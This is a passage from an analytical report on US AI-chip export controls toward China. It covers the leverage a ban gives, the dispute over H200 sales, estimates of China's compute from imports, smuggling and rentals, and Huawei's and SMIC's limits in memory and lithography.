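| 0.5 | 18% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as much |
| Perfect substitutes | 55% | 1.9 times as much |

The last column matters more for policy than the middle one. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input caps output. At 0.5, output can't exceed 20% of its original level, however many engineers the country hires. At 2, the country can recover fully by nearly tripling its other inputs, which would be expensive, but a determined government might pay for it.

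### Why leverage fades

The elasticity can rise over time. In the first months after a ban, a lab has programs written for Nvidia's hardware, a data centre wired for it and a research plan that assumes more of it, so the lab can do little to adapt. After a few years its engineers can move the software to other chips and find training methods that need less arithmetic, while domestic foundries add production lines. The same 90% cut might then reduce output to 43% rather than 18%. The calculations by Clayton and colleagues describe this medium run, in which companies have had time to rearrange their inputs.

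A ban on chip sales does little damage at first because the country's existing chips keep working, but the damage grows as its needs exceed what those chips can provide. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that compute for leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that pace continued, a country whose compute stood still would have 24% of what it needed after one year and 6% after two. The leverage from a chip ban therefore probably grows for a while before substitutes weaken it, and the ban won't produce results within weeks.

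The target can also prepare before anyone cuts it off. Clayton and colleagues show that countries expecting coercion have reason to subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict imports, even though every country ends up poorer if they all do so. A dominant country can therefore gain by committing to use its power sparingly, because others then have less reason to leave its network.

The economists John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor have studied both sides of this preparation. *Strategic (Dis)Integration* (2025) asks which industries and trading relationships a country should develop now if it expects to use trade as leverage later. *Strategic Resilience* takes the position of a small country facing a large one. When the two disagree moderately about what the large country wants, the small country subsidises factories and machines that would be useful if trade stopped altogether. When they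 disagree somewhat more, it adds subsidies that make it poorer but prevent the coercion. China is not small, but its support for SMIC and Huawei follows the same reasoning. An expensive domestic chip is worth more to the Chinese government than its performance suggests, because it also weakens the next American threat to withhold chips.

### What officials want from the controls

American officials have given several reasons for the controls, and a policy that succeeds by one of them can fail by another.

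When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the October 2022 rules, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and speed up military decisions. By that standard, the rules succeed if China's armed forces lack systems they would otherwise have. This is hard to achieve, because a government can give its military first access to chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* cites dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab. Running such a tool takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so halving China's total compute might hardly affect military users.

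Three weeks before those rules, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had given a broader aim. He said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, whereas it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Controls can be widely evaded and still achieve this aim if the gap between American and Chinese AI is wider than it would have been without them. The size of the gap alone is weak evidence that the controls worked, since American companies might have pulled ahead anyway.

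A government can bargain with a ban only if it is willing to lift the ban. In July 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. The bargain succeeds if the concession is worth more than the chips, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths is a clear example of such a trade. But an official who wants the largest possible lead would refuse to bargain chips away, and the Chinese government has no reason to offer anything for the removal of a ban it believes is permanent.

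### Selling the H200 or withholding it

People who agree that China needs American chips disagree about whether to sell them. Some want to sell China good chips, but not the best ones, so that it stays dependent. Others want to withhold them so that it stays short of compute. The dispute intensified in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China.

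That July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The argument rests on three assumptions: Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, each purchase takes money and users away from Huawei, and programs written for Nvidia's software are costly to move. The best evidence for it is Nvidia's loss of Chinese customers under the bans. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% by May and to nothing by October. Once a customer has switched, the American government can no longer threaten it with the cost of switching. But Huang has a commercial interest in the argument, and some of the fall came from Chinese officials telling companies to avoid Nvidia's chips.

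McGuire, who wants to withhold the H200, thinks Huawei is too far behind for H200 sales to China to make much difference to it. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, twice what the more optimistic public estimates suggested, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year. Three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its domestic chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire also cites DeepSeek's statements that access to compute is its biggest constraint. If Chinese labs would buy every chip they could get, imports would add to domestic production rather than replace it.

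The January 2026 rule allowed far fewer chips than McGuire had assumed. IAPS estimates that the cap was about 890,000 chips, which would still increase China's processing power by over 250% compared with the 2026 baseline IAPS projects. That percentage implies a baseline of only about 350,000 H100e, so the increase would be proportionally smaller if China has more compute than that. IAPS also objects that nobody can rule out military use once the chips are in China, which doesn't depend on the baseline.

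*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that withholding chips from China can also give the United States leverage over other countries. Suppose a third country earns 100 from using both American and Chinese AI and would earn 80 with Chinese AI alone. The United States can then demand concessions worth up to 20. If a chip ban makes Chinese AI worse, so that the country would earn only 50 with it alone, the United States can demand up to 50. In the model, withholding chips is worthwhile when American and Chinese AI products are close substitutes, even though chipmakers lose sales. When the products serve different purposes, both powers do better by trading. The model takes each country's supply of chips as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a ban encourages China to make more of its own, which is the main worry of those who want to sell.

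Few H200 chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

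American reluctance is probably not the whole explanation. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Kessler had pushed staff to approve the sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The Chinese government had its own reasons to hold back. McGuire had described its earlier refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, but the government also limited imports of better chips once they were offered. It may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or it may want to avoid depending on American chips. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but the second fits better with its support for domestic chipmakers.

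This is a serious problem for the dependence strategy, which works only if the other government lets its companies become dependent. There were no large sales, so it is still unclear whether they would have helped Chinese AI as much as McGuire and IAPS feared. The arrangement James describes is also awkward for both camps, because ByteDance and Tencent get more compute from chips they keep abroad while Huawei and its domestic rivals keep most of the home market.

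### When chip bans help Chinese chipmakers

A ban on equipment limits how many chips China can make, but a ban on chips can partly offset this by raising what Chinese customers will pay for domestic ones. Suppose a domestic chip costs as much to make as an imported chip costs to buy, but does half the work. If customers can import freely, the domestic maker has to sell at half its cost. If they can't, it can cover its full cost and perhaps make a profit. It can then afford slow and wasteful methods such as multipatterning. The revenue also pays for engineers and machines, and each batch of wafers gives the foundry practice that improves its yield.

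A ban gives less leverage if it leads China to make more of its own chips, and whether it does depends on what limits Chinese production. A ban raises production if Huawei has been losing customers to Nvidia, but changes little in the short run if Huawei already sells everything it can make. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI chip dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That suggests supply was the limit, which favours withholding chips. Over several years, a ban could do more to raise production, because companies' decisions to build new HBM plants depend partly on whether they expect competition from Nvidia.

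A government that sells chips to China needs strict equipment controls at least as much as one that withholds them, because China would depend on Nvidia only until it could make comparable chips. The hardest combination to defend is banning the chips while selling the means of making them, since this gives Chinese companies both a protected market and the tools to serve it. American policy came close to this with memory. For more than two years after the first AI chip ban, Chinese companies that weren't on the Entity List could still legally buy HBM for their own chips.

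## How much AI compute does China have, and where does it come from?

How much difference H200 sales would make depends on how much compute Chinese companies already have, and nobody knows that precisely. Nvidia's and AMD's filings give a good idea of their sales to China, but smugglers don't report theirs, and cloud companies don't disclose how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. The fullest public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips Chinese companies could have obtained, while Nick Corvino inferred the total from the AI services they run. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

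Zakaria's total has four parts:

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | About early 2026 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

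A 90% range has, in the analyst's judgment, a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, the range for the total should be somewhat narrower, because the estimates are unlikely to all be far too high or all be far too low. But the figures for smuggling and renting both depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed.

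### Chips that China bought or made

Legal imports are the best-known part of China's AI compute. China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the October 2022 ban, then about 240,000 A800s and H800s, and nearly 1.5 million H20s after the 2023 rule. The H20s add the computing power of only 224,000 H100s, about half the total from legal imports.

That conversion leaves out the H20's fast memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same shipments would equal almost 1.8 million H100s, so China's legal imports are much better for running models that answer users' questions than the H100e figure suggests.

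Among Chinese-designed chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C provide about 700,000 H100e, more than three quarters of the total. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but each is only about 15% as fast as an H100, so they add 70,500 H100e. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms make up the rest. Zakaria relies on the makers' specifications and warns that real performance is uncertain, especially with Huawei's software. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of the compute that Chinese companies own, not counting smuggled chips.

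### Smuggled chips

Most of the direct evidence on smuggling comes from cases that investigators or journalists uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects such cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The collected cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of the compute.

In one case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for may or may not be in China.

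Epoch AI lowers these figures because it assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate and that some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises them to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate of smuggled compute depends most on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators detect. If 200,000 H100e of the reported chips arrived, the true total would be 250,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Epoch AI treats both rates as plausible, and the evidence can't rule out either.

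A separate calculation starts from the Chinese market. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise them, and reporters have been able to count the dealers and ask about order sizes. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't go through dealers.

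The calculation from reported cases gives a median of 530,000 H100e, and the one from the Chinese market gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines them into a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined range is narrower than either original range because errors in the two calculations tend to offset each other. That holds only if the errors are unrelated, and some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

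Smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute inside China and 3% of the world's at the median, and most of the compute inside China at the top of the range.

Epoch AI's median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but their medians for the number of chips are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000. Much of the remaining difference comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more older chips. Both estimates build on a calculation for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public, and another big indictment could easily change it again.

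Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports a proportionally much larger gap for Taiwan, with China recording 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China.

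Part of the Taiwanese gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues base their case for smuggling on price, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They put the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each unit costs $400,000 and holds eight Blackwell chips, a common design, that would be about 220,000 chips, or roughly half a million H100e, in less than a year. At that rate, smuggling would at least match Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025.

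In SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this power figure into a number of chips by assuming 1,000 watts per chip. If that power figure includes cooling and the rest of the server, a Blackwell chip needs nearly twice as much, and the number of chips falls to around 800,000. Both chip counts are well above Epoch AI's median, but they also cover most of 2026. Only SemiAnalysis's paying customers can see the detailed data, so outsiders can't check how it reached its total.

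The evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese users is clearer than the evidence of how many do. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions among the likely recipients.

### Chips rented in other countries

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. Renting abroad was generally legal until November 2026, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide it, but the data centres' owners did not have to report it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none gave an answer. The US government may not have known either, since a US agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

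A few deals are public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (about 37,500 H100e) through a Japanese cloud provider. The biggest known project is a cluster that the US company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. One forecaster expected ByteDance and Oracle's largest cluster in Southeast Asia to reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s, or about 575,000 H100e, by summer 2026. That would be more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented chips. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones.

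King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, and thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, which comes from reported deals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. King then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips set aside for American AI labs, and made some further deductions. Chinese companies would have to outbid every other customer in the world to rent all of the remaining 9 million.

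Chinese labs can probably use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. During training, the chips mostly exchange results with one another inside the data centre. Engineers in Beijing need to send the program and the data and collect the finished model, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly affects this. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. China's limits on sending its users' data abroad are likely to be a bigger obstacle than distance.

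### Working backwards from use

Corvino's half of the ChinaTalk project estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and recommendation systems would together keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Of these, 300 million casual chatbot users account for only about 1,000 H100e, while business customers need about 50,000.

Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, so the services need about 431,000 chips installed. Training needs another 128,000, which Corvino estimates by scaling up the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model to account for other labs, failed experiments and likely under-reporting. The total is about 558,000. Corvino also assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, newly installed, idle between training runs or in reserve.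 Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million chips.

This last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. On average, 237,000 chips plus about 34,000 for training would be in use at once, and dividing that total by 0.2 gives only about 1.4 million. The 20% figure is mostly a judgement based on conversations with experts. Corvino's method gives 5.6 million chips at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The two ChinaTalk estimates are independent, but their close match looks more like luck than evidence that they are right.

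An official Chinese figure may be a better check on the chips inside China. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's supply-side article cites a government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official totals generally do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is encouragingly close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million without the rented chips. But if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 800,000 H100s. It also isn't clear whether the officials counted smuggled chips.

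### China's share of the world's compute

Published totals for China differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes only chips that suppliers appear to have sold to companies based in China, so it leaves out both smuggled and rented ones. Using ChinaTalk's figures for each source, and Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e worldwide, the share doubles as the definition widens:

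| What the total includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's raises the last two rows to about 2 million and 3 million. The third row describes access, not ownership.

By any of these definitions, the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Smuggled chips add far too little to China's total to close the gap.

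Estimates also depend on the year. King puts the compute China will own in 2026 at less than 5% of the American level. That is lower than the end-of-2025 figures imply, probably because American companies have been adding chips so much faster. Studies that include every source agree more closely on each source's share than on the total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, and they make up 52% in ChinaTalk's figures.

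The bans left China with a small share of the world's compute, but about half of what it has comes from routes the rules were meant to close or did not yet cover.

### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

New American licences might have changed this mix in 2026. One forecast put China's acquisitions for the year, excluding rented chips, at the equivalent of 320,000 B300s (90% range 150,000 to 600,000), or about 740,000 H100e by 8-bit speed. Legal H200 imports would supply about 60% of this, or about 440,000 H200s, and Huawei about 25%. The rest would come from smuggling and from Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally.

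Far fewer reached mainland China. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if all ten Chinese companies approved by the US government had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, less than a quarter of the forecast. This fits Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips.

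About another 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already passed the American controls. The forecast underestimated how many H200s would clear those controls and wrongly expected the Chinese government to let them in. If the government had admitted them all, the H200 alone would have supplied about four fifths of the compute that the forecast expected from all sources combined.

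Part of the explanation is probably the wish to avoid depending on American chips, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes as common in China. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) predicted that Chinese chipmakers would take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. But a large market share doesn't guarantee a large supply. If Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the missing H200s, Chinese companies will have less compute than the forecast projected, unless they smuggle or rent more.

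### How much could the new rule remove?

The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens the largest and most modern part of this supply. If it ended all foreign rentals, China would lose about 1 million H100e by ChinaTalk's median estimate, or a little over a third of the compute it can use. But the exemption for recommender systems and the threshold of about 760 H100s will protect some rentals. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

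Nobody has published figures for how much these exceptions cover, so the estimates here assume that 20% of rented compute falls outside the rule. If American officials refuse every licence, China would lose about 820,000 H100e, or 29% of its total. If they license three quarters of the existing business, it would lose about 200,000, or 7%. The uncertainty about how much compute China rents is just as large. With ChinaTalk's low and high figures for renting, China would lose between 480,000 and 1.4 million H100e if every licence were refused.

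Early signs suggest that the rule will restrict new capacity faster than it removes old capacity. Nvidia was already limiting the trade before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners had to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. By late November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply cloud firms that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Thousands of B300s had come up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and B300 rental prices had fallen about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly paused loans for such projects.

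The fate of chips that already serve Chinese companies is harder to predict. Many customers in Southeast Asia have reserved compute for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so an operator that fails to get a licence by February would have to break a long contract or risk losing future supplies of American chips. Most would probably give up the Chinese customer, since a data centre can't expand or replace its hardware without new chips. But officials may prefer to license some existing contracts, especially where an abrupt end would bankrupt the owner. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which gives operators grounds to object. Chinese companies therefore seem more likely to lose a few hundred thousand H100e of this compute during 2027 than nearly all of it, though the outcome depends on decisions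 that haven't been made.

The Chinese government could offset much of the damage by letting the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong into mainland China. They would replace more than half of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, although the H200 is a generation older than the Blackwell chips in the newest foreign data centres.

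## How far do the equipment bans hold back Chinese chipmaking?

If Chinese companies lose the chips they rent abroad, they will depend more on AI chips made in China. SMIC has to print most of these without EUV machines, which makes them slower and more expensive. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories have only just begun to produce. For now, the shortage of HBM limits how many chips China can make more than the lack of EUV does.

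### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The tightest wires on a typical 7 nm-class chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, and those on a 5 nm-class chip have a half-pitch of about 14. DUV can only print down to about 36 nanometres in one exposure, so SMIC has to use multipatterning for these layers.

In the simplest form of multiple patterning, the foundry prints every other line first and the rest in a second pass. If the second pattern lands slightly to one side, some gaps come out too narrow and others too wide. ASML's current flagship immersion machine can place one pattern over another to within 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), but even an error of that size is an eighth of the width of a 20-nanometre line.

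Foundries can avoid much of this error with a self-aligned method. They print widely spaced ridges, cover them with a thin film, and etch the film until it remains only on the ridges' sides. Removing the ridges then leaves two thin walls in place of each one, which doubles the number of lines without a second exposure. Repeating the process gives four lines per ridge. But foundries need more exposures to cut the long, parallel walls into separate wires, and those exposures also have to line up.

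SMIC doesn't publish what this costs, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose that ten layers which EUV could print in one exposure each need four with DUV. That adds 30 exposures per wafer. The flagship DUV machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, so a foundry making 70,000 wafers a month would need about nine more running nonstop. SMIC would need more than that, because its machines are older and each pass also takes time on other equipment, but a company with a large stock of DUV machines can spare them. Lost yield probably costs more. If each extra pass ruined just 1% of the dies, 30 passes would ruin 26%.

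Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that even ASML's older 1980-series machines could make 7 nm-class chips, and probably more advanced ones if someone subsidised production to make up for the poor throughput and yield. SMIC seems to have done so. Its latest process, N+3, is in mass production, though people disagree about whether to call it 7 nm or 5 nm. The next one, N+4, should fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because TSMC is improving too.

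### Why Huawei shrank its dies

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the 910C's dies and SMIC will have to make most of the 950's.

The yield formula, *e*^(−*DA*), shows how much the change could help. SMIC's defect density is secret, so assume 0.3 defects per square centimetre:

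- a 665 mm² die has a yield of *e*^(−0.3 × 6.65), or about 14%;
- a 400 mm² die has a yield of *e*^(−0.3 × 4), or about 30%.

SMIC would get more than twice as much working silicon from the same wafer. The assumed defect density may be close to the actual one. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten good Ascend dies from a wafer that holds roughly sixty, and a 14% yield would give about eight.

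The smaller dies are also slower. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 from 2022. At the same defect density, about two thirds of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres would work. According to Patel and colleagues, this yield made phone chips a better use of SMIC's scarce advanced wafers in 2025 than AI chips.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

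In September 2026 Epoch AI published a detailed estimate of Huawei's chip output. Memory limits production, so Epoch's researchers worked out how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get and how many chips that would supply.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
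| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's total would be 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, or at most 6% at the favourable end of the estimate's range.

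The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This gives Epoch AI's total only limited support, because half of that total comes from another report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figures are even less certain, because they assume that unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products came from selling HBM to China. But smuggled memory is a small part of the total, so an error there wouldn't change the comparison with Nvidia much.

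### Why memory runs out first

Huawei has been relying on stockpiled HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before the American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips, which use eight stacks each, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests they saw memory as the more urgent problem too.

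HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If adding each layer succeeds 95% of the time, about 66% of eight-layer stacks work. If it succeeds 84% of the time, only a quarter do. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, seems to be closer to the second case. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the kind used in the H200, with yields of only 20 to 30%. A company would normally wait for better yields, so the decision shows how badly Chinese chip designers need the memory. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes CXMT's production as small so far.

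No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Yet Huawei was already shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would require nearly a million working stacks. Either CXMT and XMC have made more HBM than is publicly known, or the estimate is too high, or some of Huawei's memory comes from abroad.

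Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could do using only Chinese-made HBM, excluding the stockpile, smuggling and slower memory. In that case, the gap with Nvidia is much wider, but its cause changes over time.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

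CXMT is expected to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, and its yields should improve, which would remove most of the memory gap. But the speed of Nvidia's chips is increasing faster than that of Huawei's, so each gigabyte of memory Huawei obtains serves a processor that is weaker relative to Nvidia's. By 2028 Huawei could use Chinese HBM to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

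The 2028 figures depend heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, though Nvidia reportedly first planned a terabyte. If each chip had a terabyte, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same supply of HBM, and its lead over Huawei in total compute would shrink from about 100-fold to something like 25-fold. The gap is also narrower when measured by memory bandwidth, at about 32-fold in 2028. Huawei remains far behind in all of these estimates, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 1%.

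### Catching up without denser transistors

Once memory is less scarce, Huawei's main problem will be the speed of its chips. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. If it succeeds, the 970 will come close to the performance of a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. SMIC's N+4 process would provide only a small part of the planned fourfold gain, so Huawei would have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package. Larger dies lower yields, and a failed package wastes every good die and memory stack inside it.

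Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of logic. It has started with phone processors, and reports a 54% increase in transistor density for the first one. AI chips are much harder to stack because they run far hotter and their larger dies are more likely to have defects. Both layers have to work, so if 70% of small phone dies are good, about half of randomly paired stacks will be good. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies and about 1% of stacks would be good. Testing dies before joining them would help, but the wasted silicon would still be expensive.

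Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies. Export controls restrict stacking only lightly, because most of the machines that align and join the layers need no licence. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, was getting 45% of its sales from China by the end of 2025. The controls cover more of the equipment for connecting three or more layers, and Huawei would probably need that many to match TSMC's best density.

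### Where the optimists differ

Forecasts of China's chip production can seem contradictory because they count different things. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. American Affairs forecasts roughly 70,000 for SMIC by the end of 2026 and close to 100,000 for the whole country, including new factories linked to Huawei.

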